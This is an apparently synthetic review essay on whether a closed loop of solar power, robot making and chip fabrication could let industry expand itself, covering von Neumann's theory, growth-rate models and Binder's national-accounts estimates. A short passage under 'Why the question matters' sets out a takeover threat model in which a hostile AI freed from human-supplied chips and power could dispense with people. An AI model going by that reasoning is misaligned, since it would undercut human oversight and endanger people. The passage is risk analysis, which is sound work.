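# Closed loops of solar power, robot manufacturing and chip fabrication as a path to self-expanding industry

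## The proposed loop and how to tell whether it is closed

A closed loop is a set of industries that together make every input they need to run and to build more of themselves. In the proposed loop, solar power would run factories that make robots and computer chips, and artificial intelligence (AI) would direct the robots as they build more solar farms, factories and chip plants. People would do little or none of the work. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied machinery that builds more of itself, often for use on the Moon, and progress in AI has revived the idea for industry on Earth.

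According to *The Closed Loop* (2026), a blog essay that reproduces the post, Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on 8 February 2026 that conventional currency "will just get in the way" once there is a closed loop from solar energy generation to robot manufacturing to chip fabrication to AI. Musk said much the same about money in June, arguing that robots will produce goods faster than the money supply grows (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*). He also has plans for some of the links, including a chip plant for robots, cars and spacecraft (Fortune, March 2026) and solar panels made on the Moon (Business Today, 2026, *Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power*).

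The forecast about whether money would survive involves prices and ownership, but it depends on whether the loop can close. That question therefore comes first, and it is about steel, glass, reagents and time.

### Round the loop

Once it is running, a solar farm needs only sunlight, land and some upkeep. Building one takes purified silicon for the cells, glass to cover them, aluminium for the frames, copper for the wiring and steel for the supports. It also takes inverters and transformers to convert the current into a form factories can use, and batteries to supply it at night. The farm produces electricity, which is a large part of what industry consumes but not all of it. Conventional steelmaking, for instance, uses coal both to remove oxygen from iron ore and to supply heat.

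A robot factory takes in much the same things as a car plant, which Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, lists as metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Its output is, in effect, labour. "Robot" is used broadly here, and the robotic workforce in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes self-driving excavators, cranes and arms on factory floors. No single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), think it more plausible that an array of machines across a set of factories will make parts for machines that make parts for machines, and that only the array as a whole will reproduce.

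In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, a 2016 engineering paper, Ellery puts the cost of a chip fab at about $10 billion and counts around 30 complex physical and chemical processes inside it, which require a large inventory of reagents. The finished chips go into robots, data centres and the solar farm's inverters, so the stages form more of a web than a single loop.

AI uses computing hardware and electricity, and provides the rest of the loop with designs, schedules and moment-to-moment control of machines. Binder's longer study, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, assumes an eight-processor server that draws about 12 kilowatts, and adds roughly 60% to the server's price for the building, cooling, power equipment and networking.

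This list of four leaves out most of heavy industry. Mines and quarries have to supply ore, quartz and limestone, and chemical plants acids, gases, solvents and plastics. Machine tools, which cut and press metal into shape, make the parts of nearly every machine, including other machine tools. Trucks, ships and railways carry all of it. Binder works from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 set distinguishes 402 industries.

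A loop could drop many of those 402, such as childcare, that solar panels don't need. How many it could drop is an open question. In the discussion around *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a post from January 2026, one contributor proposes a core of machine tools, wire and sheet mills, electric motors and "too many more to count", which AI could run and which might then grow without labour. The contributor grants that this core would be hard to split off and still very big, though much smaller than today's manufacturing.

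### What counts as closed

Closure is the share of a system's own requirements that it supplies itself, and full closure is 100%. For parts, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give a simple test. Imagine breaking the factory and all its machines down into components. If the factory cannot make every one of them, it does not have parts closure. They then name three broader requirements:

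- Matter closure: the system can handle and transform materials in every way that building itself requires.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to power that work.
- Information closure: it can command and control every process involved.

A closed loop still takes in sunlight and ore from its surroundings, but it gathers them itself, without an outside supplier.

Freitas and Merkle argue that full information closure is possible because computer viruses and other self-copying programs exist. This is weak support for an industrial loop. A virus copies itself on a computer that somebody else built and powers, and it doesn't have to run industrial equipment such as a blast furnace. Musk's version relies on AI to do that. Whether it can depends on the capabilities of AI and robots, and the existence of self-copying software is little evidence either way.

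Besides being able to make every kind of part, a system must make enough of each and make it fast enough, conditions that Freitas and Merkle take from NASA's 1980 study of lunar factories. A plant that can make all its own bearings will still shrink if they wear out faster than it makes them. For Ellery, a fully closed factory makes both its own components and everything needed to manufacture them. Designs tend to grow out of control under this requirement, because each item the factory can't make calls for a new machine, and the factory can't make some of that machine's parts either. Ellery's remedy is to use fewer kinds of materials, parts and processes, starting by leaving out the modern chip fab, which Ellery judges "totally infeasible" inside a self-replicating system. That judgment concerns a small package of machinery landed on the Moon and carries much less weight for an industry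 on Earth that starts with existing fabs, but it does identify chip fabrication as the link in Musk's chain that is hardest to shrink.

There is a formal version of the test. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) uses a model due to the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, in which the net supply of each commodity $i$ is

$$s_i = e_i + \sum_k r_k\,(b_{ik} - a_{ik})$$

Here $e_i$ is the amount of commodity $i$ that nature provides, $r_k$ is the rate at which production process $k$ runs, and $b_{ik}$ and $a_{ik}$ are the amounts of commodity $i$ that process $k$ makes and uses at unit rate. A set of rates is feasible if no $s_i$ falls below zero. If only sunlight, land and minerals count as endowment, feasibility becomes a test of closure. For example, nature provides no photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs spread on silicon wafers. If no process in the system makes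 it either, running a fab at all pushes the supply of photoresist below zero. The only feasible rate for the fab is then zero, and nothing that needs a new chip gets built. An expanding loop must also make more of each machine than wears out, so the list of commodities has to include the machines.

(The economy in this model maximises consumption weighted by price. So a fully automated economy can still have prices, and closing the loop would not be enough to get rid of them.)

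The photoresist example also shows why a single percentage can mislead. If a factory makes a 60-kilogram robot but buys in the 600-gram processor module, the robot is 99% home-made by mass but cannot work without the module. If the outside supplier sells a million modules a year, the factory can finish at most a million robots a year, and raising the home-made share to 99.9% by mass would not raise that limit. A stockpile would soon run out if the robot population kept doubling, because each doubling uses as many modules as all the existing robots contain. Fifteen spare modules for every robot in service would last exactly four doublings.

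Closure by mass became a common yardstick because much of this literature is about space, where freight is the main cost. Freitas and Merkle cite preliminary studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90–96%. At 96%, only a twenty-fifth of a lunar factory's material would have to be shipped from Earth. Engineers call the imported remainder "vitamin parts". Microelectronics usually top the list, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. On Earth freight hardly matters, and the important questions are who else can make the part and how quickly they can make more.

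A claim of closure also depends on which inputs the system is given. NASA's study, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), sets out milestones in which a system first duplicates itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, then from only feedstock such as refined metal, and then from only raw materials. The RepRap, a 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts, has not reached the first milestone because it cannot assemble itself. As Ellery points out, it also does not make its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors.

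Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came much closer. Begun in 1918, it took in iron ore, coal and limestone and made its own steel, glass and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% parts closure in the manufacture of cars. But a plant that makes every part of its cars may still be far from making every part of its own equipment, such as its rolling mills.

### Seed, growth rate and doubling time

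The seed of a self-expanding system is the stock of machines it starts from. Freitas and Zachary (1981) designed a lunar factory to grow from a seed of 100 tons. On Earth the obvious seed is the existing economy, which is vastly larger. But *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the sequel to Binder's study, finds that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, for the fastest growth.

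A system that puts a constant share of its output into copying itself grows exponentially, at a steady rate $g$ per year. Its doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by $g$. At a rate of 0.693 per year, the system doubles every year. (The year's increase is 100% rather than 69.3% because machines built early in the year build more machines before it ends.) At 0.03 per year, a more familiar rate for a national economy, doubling takes 23 years. A 100-ton seed that doubled every year would pass 100,000 tons in a decade.

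If every new machine needs a fixed quantity of an imported part, the system can't grow faster than the supply of that part once any stockpile is gone. A loop that is 99% closed and could otherwise double every year will eventually grow at only 5% a year if the supply of the missing 1% grows at 5% a year.

### The input that factories cannot make

The world economy already passes most of these tests. It makes all its own machines, including fabs, from ore and energy. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar argument about the United States alone, that its factories can evidently produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The argument is stronger for the world, because so much machinery crosses borders. Freitas and Merkle would call such an economy self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That definition is reasonable for engineering, but it leaves out the fact that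 matters most for growth, which is that people are an input too.

Workers are also an input that "you cannot manufacture", as Binder puts it. A country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so it has little reason to build them. According to Binder, this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. If robots and computers could do every task in production, an assumption known as full automation, factories could make their own workers, and output could go back into making more of everything. Binder estimates that output would then double roughly every year.

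Automation may not reach every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, attribute most past productivity growth in the United States to improving machines. They find that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. Tasks that still need people improve slowly, and these "weak links" hold back everything that depends on them. Binder answers that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. The strength of this answer depends on which tasks remain, as well as on their share of the total. It is a good answer if the last task is something like sorting parcels, but a much weaker one if the task is maintaining the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which few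 of the freed workers could learn quickly.

### Why the question matters

Davidson and Hadshar argue that if such a loop grew fast, a nation ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A country with few people but many robots could build more weapons than a populous one.

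Binder is equally worried about what happens inside states. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens leverage over them. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every ruler in that position.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems. They run on chips and electricity that people supply, so a hostile system that got rid of those people would soon stop working. A closed loop would remove that dependence. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover pass through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make the danger arrive sooner. They present all of this analysis as a rough note and have limited confidence in it.

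All of these arguments depend on closure by function. A state or an AI that can make everything its industry needs except one imported processor still relies on whoever makes that processor.

Several kinds of evidence help show how close such a loop is. Growth theory gives the conditions under which a system that reinvests its output keeps expanding. National accounts provide an estimate of how fast it would expand, assuming full automation has already happened. Energy accounting shows how long solar equipment takes to generate as much energy as went into it, and materials accounting shows which ores, fuels and land would run short. Supply-chain studies of robots and chips identify the parts that few firms can make and show how fast output has grown. The lunar factory designs are the most thorough attempts to work out how small a nearly closed system could be, though nobody has built one.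 Working machines and plants show how much of the loop runs without people today.

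## The theory of machines that reproduce and the growth they allow

Two pieces of work by the mathematician John von Neumann underlie most later thinking about self-expanding industry. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he described a design for a machine that builds a copy of itself, which bears on whether self-reproduction is possible. His model from the 1930s of an economy that reinvests everything it makes bears on how fast self-reproduction could go.

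### A machine that builds its own copy

In his 1949 lectures, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann concluded that machines above some level of complexity can build others at least as complex as themselves, while machines below it can build only simpler ones. A machine that builds another must hold a complete description of it, plus rules for putting it together, so one might expect each generation to be simpler than the last. Machine tools fit this pattern, since they are more complicated than the parts they cut, but living things do not. Von Neumann thought the threshold was probably millions of parts, though he had no good estimate.

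His machine floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and logic elements. It consists of:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order;
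- a stored description, written φ(A + B + C), which is a chain of rigid pieces that encodes how to build A, B and C.

The controller, C, first has the copier, B, copy the machine's description. It then has the builder, A, make a new A, B and C from one copy, which A uses up. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases them together.

The population's growth rate depends on how many copies of the description B makes. In the basic version, B turns the original description into two. A uses up one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has none left and cannot reproduce again. Only one machine can reproduce at a time, and the population rises by one each generation. If B instead makes three copies, the parent keeps one and the population doubles each generation.

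The machine's description cannot contain itself, because the description inside it would need to contain another, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided this regress by having the constructor follow the description as instructions and the copier duplicate it. Ellery points out that DNA replication follows the same logic.

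Von Neumann later recast the argument using a grid of cells that switch between a few states. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes this version in full. The plan of a machine that fills N cells takes up at least 2N + 12 cells, so it cannot fit inside the machine, but a copier of fixed size can still duplicate a plan of any length.

Von Neumann preferred to have the machine copy from a description, though inspecting itself and copying what it finds might seem simpler. He argued that probing an active machine sets off reactions that change it, whereas a description does not change while the copier reads it.

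The scheme can also make other products. If the description covers A, B, C and another machine, D, every cycle produces a D as well as a copy. A random error in the part that describes D passes to all later generations, while an error in A, B or C usually leaves the machine or its offspring sterile.

Von Neumann's work establishes that self-reproduction is logically possible. For the solar loop, this removes one worry about information closure, because a machine can carry enough information to build itself. It does almost nothing to show that the loop can supply its own matter or energy. Von Neumann admitted that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also left the question of fuel for later. In his model, every weld lands in the right place and every part fits, whereas a real factory has to make its own bearings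 to within a few micrometres, using machines whose own bearings are wearing out.

Whether a machine counts as reproducing itself can depend on which parts are treated as elementary. Von Neumann warned that if those parts are as capable as whole organisms, the problem of explaining reproduction disappears by definition. The same applies to a robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made motors and processor boards.

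Others have since worked out the grid version in detail. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), Pesavento described a complete machine based on it. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999), J. Storrs Hall noted that the version with physical parts lacked even one detailed design. NASA's 1980 team took the theory as given and used its lunar factory study to ask what the theory leaves out, namely which functions a real system needs and whether lunar materials could supply them.

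### How payback times set the growth rate

Machines that reproduce are attractive because they allow exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle describe how a working group at a 1979 NASA workshop compared two ways to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. A plant that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that also copied itself would need less than 20.

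How fast such a system can double depends on what its industries need from one another. Von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first published in German in 1937, analyzes this dependence. It treats goods as made chiefly from each other, often in circles, as when steel goes into the machines that make steel. The full model allows several ways of making each good and is solved for the best combination. A simpler version with one method per good is enough to show how the growth rate arises.

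Let $x_i$ be the yearly output of sector $i$. Let $R_{ij}$ be the output of sector $i$ needed to add one unit a year of capacity in sector $j$, counting upkeep and the inputs to the inputs. Each entry is an amount divided by an amount per year, so it comes out in years. If the system reinvests everything it makes, then

$$x_i = \sum_j R_{ij}\,\frac{dx_j}{dt}$$

In steady growth every sector expands at the same rate $g$, so $dx_j/dt = g\,x_j$ and

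$$R\,x = \frac{1}{g}\,x$$

This makes $x$ an eigenvector of $R$, a mix of outputs that the matrix scales without changing the proportions, and $1/g$ the eigenvalue, or scaling factor. A matrix can have several eigenvalues, but if every sector depends at least indirectly on every other, only the largest has a mix with all outputs positive. The Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate possible, is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $R$.

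The diagonal entry $R_{jj}$ is sector $j$'s payback time, the time its capital needs to produce enough of its own product to replace itself. No sector can grow faster than $1/R_{jj}$, the rate it would reach if it put all its output into its own expansion. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a later instalment of Binder's study, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and generates 10 a day. Its energy payback time is ten days, so an economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week at the fastest.

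A two-sector case, with invented numbers, shows how the links interact. Suppose that adding one unit a year of energy capacity takes 1.0 units of energy and 0.3 units of machinery, and that adding one unit a year of machine capacity takes 0.2 units of energy and 0.1 units of machinery:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The payback times are 1.0 year for energy and 0.1 year for machines. The cross terms, 0.2 and 0.3, have a product of 0.06. The largest eigenvalue is

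$$\lambda = \frac{1.1 + \sqrt{(1.0-0.1)^2 + 4 \times 0.06}}{2} \approx 1.06 \text{ years}$$

so the system grows at 0.94 a year and doubles in 8.8 months. The table shows what happens when one payback time improves and everything else stays the same.

| Case | Largest eigenvalue (years) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.06 | 8.8 |
| Machine payback falls from 0.1 to 0.01 year | 1.06 | 8.8 |
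| Energy payback falls from 1.0 to 0.1 year | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Energy payback falls to zero | 0.30 | 2.5 |

A tenfold improvement in machines does almost nothing here, because energy is the slow link. The same improvement in energy makes growth only about three times faster, because the exchange between the sectors then becomes the limit. Energy capacity needs machines, and machine capacity needs energy. Going further and cutting the energy payback to zero saves less than half a month. (In practice a panel that took less energy to build would probably take less machinery too. If every entry in the matrix fell tenfold, growth would be ten times faster.)

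The eigenvector gives the mix of energy and machinery that grows fastest. At the starting point, this mix has 3.2 units of energy output for each unit of machinery, and about nine-tenths of the machinery is used to build energy capacity. After the tenfold improvement in energy, the mix has only 0.8 units of energy output per unit of machinery. An economy with a different mix has to rebalance before it can reach its maximum growth rate, which is the problem Binder found with the United States.

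These calculations also assume that new capacity starts work at once. With a half-year construction lag between committing the inputs and getting the first output, the starting system doubles in 12.4 months instead of 8.8, and the faster one in 5.8 months instead of 2.9. Delay slows a fast system proportionally more because the committed resources could otherwise have multiplied further during the lag.

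### When some parts come from outside

A system that imports a few parts grows like a closed one at first. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches 102,400 tonnes after ten. If imported parts make up 4% of each new machine's mass, in line with the best closure in the space-manufacturing studies that Freitas and Merkle cite, the first year's growth needs 4 tonnes of imports and the tenth year's needs 2,048.

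Now suppose that the supplier can deliver at most 100 tonnes a year. The limit has no effect for five years, by which time the system weighs 3,200 tonnes. The sixth doubling would take 128 tonnes of imports. From then on the system can add only 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500 tonnes a year, however many robots and solar panels it has. Growth becomes linear, and by the end of year ten the system weighs 15,700 tonnes, less than a sixth of what it would have reached with unlimited imports. (A stockpile of the imports it didn't need in the early years would put this off by a year or two.)

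Replacing worn-out machines limits growth further. If machines last ten years and their replacements need the same share of imports, the system stops growing at 25,000 tonnes, because all 100 tonnes of imports then go into replacements.

Improving closure by cutting the imported share from 4% to 0.4% would raise the linear rate to 25,000 tonnes a year. However, it would delay the point at which imports limit growth by only a little over three doublings, or about three years.

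### Would money get in the way?

Musk's prediction about money fits badly with this model. According to QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a solution includes a set of prices and an interest factor, as well as the expansion rate and how intensively each process runs. The prices come from the same matrix as the growth rate and measure how much each good is worth to further growth.

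In the two-sector example, a unit of machinery is worth 0.21 units of energy at the starting point and 0.82 units when energy payback falls tenfold. A manager who kept using the old value would value machines at about a quarter of their worth and waste them. The robots in a closed loop would constantly face similar choices about allocation, such as whether to use the next tonne of copper for motors or transformers.

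HET Website's *Von Neumann System* sets out the rules these prices follow. A good in surplus has a price of zero, and a process that costs more than it earns does not run. Musk is partly right, since some things would be free, such as sunlight as long as there was empty desert to put panels on. But not everything can be free at once. If the system had spare amounts of every good, it could grow faster, so at its maximum growth rate at least one good is scarce and has a positive price.

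The interest rate in the model equals the growth rate. At 0.94 a year, a machine that arrives a year from now is worth only 39% as much as one that arrives today. Faster growth lowers that percentage, so scheduling matters more. If the owners consume part of their profits, growth falls below the interest rate. HET Website gives growth as the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits they save. If they spent half their profits, the doubling time in the example would rise from 8.8 months to about 18.

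The prices are exchange ratios, so they don't require coins or bank accounts. A single owner of the whole loop could use them for internal bookkeeping without paying anyone, much like the planner in Kantorovich's model. Musk could therefore be right about currency in that special case. If one company owned the mines and another the fabs, they would need a way to settle what they owed each other, and money is the usual way. Musk also argues that goods will multiply faster than the money supply, but this suggests that prices would fall, and people would have little reason to stop using dollars that buy more.

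### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

Theory can be used to calculate a growth rate from a table of payback times, but the table has to come from choosing a technology and working out what each machine takes to build. Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, did part of this work in *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995).

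They wanted to address climate change by turning carbon dioxide into rock, and decided that the machinery would be unaffordable unless it built itself, according to Bass's magazine report from the same year, *Robot, Build Thyself*. They proposed a field of solar panels with a colony of small specialised robots, which they called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Some would scrape up desert soil and carry it to electric furnaces. Others would shape the metals and silicon into parts, or assemble the parts into more panels and auxons. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would be 10–30 centimetres in size, with about one for every 10 square metres, and would run on a grid of electrified ceramic track. The population would double every three to six months.

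The chemistry is the most developed part of the design. Ordinary soil contains plenty of iron, aluminium and silicon, but mostly bound to oxygen. Smelters normally extract aluminium using cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and fluoride is scarce. Lackner and Wendt's design instead removes the oxygen with silicon and carbon, at up to 2,300°C, then recovers both for reuse. The cycle separates the ten most common elements in desert topsoil and, after an initial supply, needs no chemicals made from anything else. Bass reports that industry had already tried reactions of this kind. Reynolds Metals had built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much.

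Lackner and Wendt thought that high energy use would not matter to a system with so much solar power. This is doubtful while the system is growing, because energy that heats a furnace cannot also build panels. Hot chemistry therefore lengthens the energy payback time, which mattered most in the two-sector example. Lackner and Wendt partly addressed this by using only common elements, so the system avoids processing far more soil than it turns into machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, they also acknowledged that hydrogen is very likely to leak at such temperatures.

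A larger gap is that the paper does not show materials closure. Freitas and Merkle note that it never specifies which elements the auxons, the furnaces, the temperature sensors or the chip-making plant consist of. The ten common elements do not include copper, so the wiring would probably have to be aluminium. They also do not include boron, and solar cells and chips need a tiny amount of it, or a substitute, in their silicon to work. Bass lists computer chips with rods and cogs as things that pose "no conceptual difficulty" once the metals are ready, but Ellery thinks chip-making is roughly where a small self-replicating system breaks down.

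Lackner and Wendt did not produce a detailed design. They looked for a bottleneck or a law of nature that would rule out self-reproducing machines, and found none. But their search left out how the chips get made, so it could easily have missed the worst bottleneck. They estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range that suggests much of the design was still open.

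Bass describes a colony the size of a football field that doubles every six months and could cover North America in ten years. But at that rate it would double only twenty times in ten years, reaching about 5,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. To cover North America in that time, it would have to double about every four months, which is within the range that Freitas and Merkle report.

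Geometry also limits growth. Freitas and Merkle point out that on a surface, a unit surrounded by its own copies has no room for another. If only the units at the edge can reproduce, exponential growth gives way after a few generations to quadratic growth, in which the population rises with the square of the number of generations. A colony can avoid this by shipping what it makes in the middle to the edge, but the distances become large. A circular colony of a million square kilometres that doubled every six months would have to extend its whole edge outward by about a kilometre a day. New panels and robots would travel nearly 200 kilometres on average to reach the edge, on tracks built for shoebox-sized machines.

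No general law gives the missing payback times. Freitas and Merkle plot replication time against mass for various designs and find that it rises roughly as the fourth root of mass. The auxon (about 20 kilograms, four and a half months), a lunar factory (100 tons, one year) and a space probe (443 tons, 53.7 years) all lie close to the line. But under a fourth-root rule, the probe should take less than one and a half times as long as the factory to copy itself, not 54 times as long. Nobody has built any of the three, so these times are only their designers' estimates.

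## Estimates from national accounts: how fast a fully automated economy could double

Governments record what each industry buys and how much equipment it holds, so payback times for an existing economy can be estimated from data. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses American records to estimate that industrial output could double about once a year if AI and robots did all the work. Later parts cover how long today's economy would take to reach that pace and whether different production methods would raise it.

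### Building the estimate

The main source is the US input-output tables for 2017. Binder keeps the 398 products that the tables also list as industries, and combines them with official accounts of equipment and buildings to make three matrices. The first, $A$, gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. The second, $B$, gives the dollars of equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output. The third, $D$, gives the yearly cost of replacing what wears out. Together they yield the matrix of payback times that von Neumann's model requires:

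$$R = (I - A - D)^{-1} B$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The growth rate is again 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $R$, assuming people consume nothing and all output goes into expansion. Binder also adds the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

A rough calculation shows why the estimate is near one doubling a year. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion of final output in 2017. If all of it could have been added to the country's $34 trillion stock of productive capital, the stock would have grown at about 0.57 a year, ignoring wear. The detailed calculation subtracts wear but also shifts production toward the industries most needed for growth. With free labour and plants running their present hours, it gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time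 of 1.1 years.

The next step adds the cost of robots and computers. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers on $70,000 a year each. Such a robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. Every automated job, manual or not, also needs computing. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers.

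The 2017 tables contain no industry that makes such robots, so Binder constructs one from existing industries. Its purchases are a weighted mix of those made by manufacturers of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), and its factory is assumed to be a car plant. These are reasonable guesses about a product that nobody yet makes in bulk, but they do not come from the national accounts, and neither do the robot's price or the computing each job needs.

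### From free labour to a realistic rate

Including robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. A fully automated economy would therefore devote far more of its output to buildings and machinery than to robots and computing.

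The table shows how the annual rate changes as Binder adds each complication. "Emergency" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column of rates is a theoretical limit, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week.

| Cumulative assumptions | Present hours | Emergency | 168 hours | Doubling time, emergency (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
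| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing paid for | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

Working hours matter more than the price of robots. American construction crews work about 40 hours a week, and their equipment stands idle for the other 128. Robots could work those hours without night-shift pay. These figures leave out the faster wear that longer running may cause, but Binder finds that wear in proportion to use would lower the emergency rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

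To test the labour costs, Binder makes the robot body ten times as expensive and has each job need ten times as much computing. Binder's August 2026 essay for a general audience says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. But in the study, at present hours, the growth rate falls by about four-tenths, from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is a significant loss, though the economy would still grow far faster than any today.

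A factor of ten is also a mild test for computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a worker took a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, a $425,000 server would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130. Even with free electricity, it would then take nearly five years to earn back its price, instead of about two and a half weeks. In a reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, Binder agrees that a thousandfold increase could be a strong drag, but expects falling costs to remove it before long.

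The allowance for mining and energy doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to cover poorer ores and a shift away from fossil fuels. Construction lags reduce the growth rate a little more. Because a factory's capital is added throughout construction, it sits unused for about half the construction time on average. Binder's main case assumes that buildings wait six months, which corresponds to a year's construction, and equipment one month. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Even if buildings waited two years, the 0.79 rate would fall only to 0.49, and output would double every 1.4 years.

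### Consumption and other countries

People will not let an economy reinvest everything. In the standard economic model of saving, the planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later, and growth is roughly the maximum rate divided by a number that measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Estimates of this number range from about 1 to 2. At 2, growth is about half the maximum rate, as in the last row of the table. In the August essay, Binder estimates a doubling time of 20 months if owners reinvest half of what the economy makes, and notes that the flow of goods to people would double at the same rate.

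The saving rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it can't be determined from engineering facts. Other models are just as sensitive to it. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in which the gap between those two growth rates comes only from how saving responds to automation. Binder expects competition to keep saving high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

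To see whether the United States is a special case, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Faulty or distorted data make the results for Ireland and the United Kingdom unusable. Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The international tables also give 0.54 for the United States, rather than 0.61, because they divide the economy into only 45 industries.

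This check shows that the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry, but it cannot establish that the method is sound, because it applies the same method to similar accounts. It also leaves out China for lack of reliable data, which is a serious gap because so much of the world's manufacturing is there. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use a different method and reach a similar figure, tentatively estimating that robots built with current physical technology and directed by abundant AI could double in number in about a year.

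### Getting there from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, compared with 17.1% in that mix, and primary metals make up 0.6%, compared with 6.7%. In the second part of the study, Binder models how long the shift to that mix would take.

A simple version treats the automated economy as a new sector that starts from nothing. Investors put a fixed share of national output into it each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only seven years because 130 is about seven doublings, and the new sector doubles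 roughly once a year. So a small group of determined investors could start the process largely on their own, provided they could buy what they needed.

Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries. In effect, a planner decides each month how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people keep consuming what they consume today. If the horizon is long enough, the planner does best to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final goal near the end, whether that goal is more electricity or more shoes.

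Binder prefers to measure progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, since everything needs energy. The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes without construction lags.

| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots and computing paid for, present hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
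| Robots and computing paid for, emergency hours | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and power doubles last. The machinery industry is so small that diverting even a few percent of national output to it multiplies its size. Power grows more slowly because it is already a large industry, households keep using their share of the electricity, and each dollar of yearly electricity sales requires about $7.60 of capital. Much of that capital consists of turbines, transformers and steel, so the industries that make these have to grow first. Once they have, the second doubling of power is much faster.

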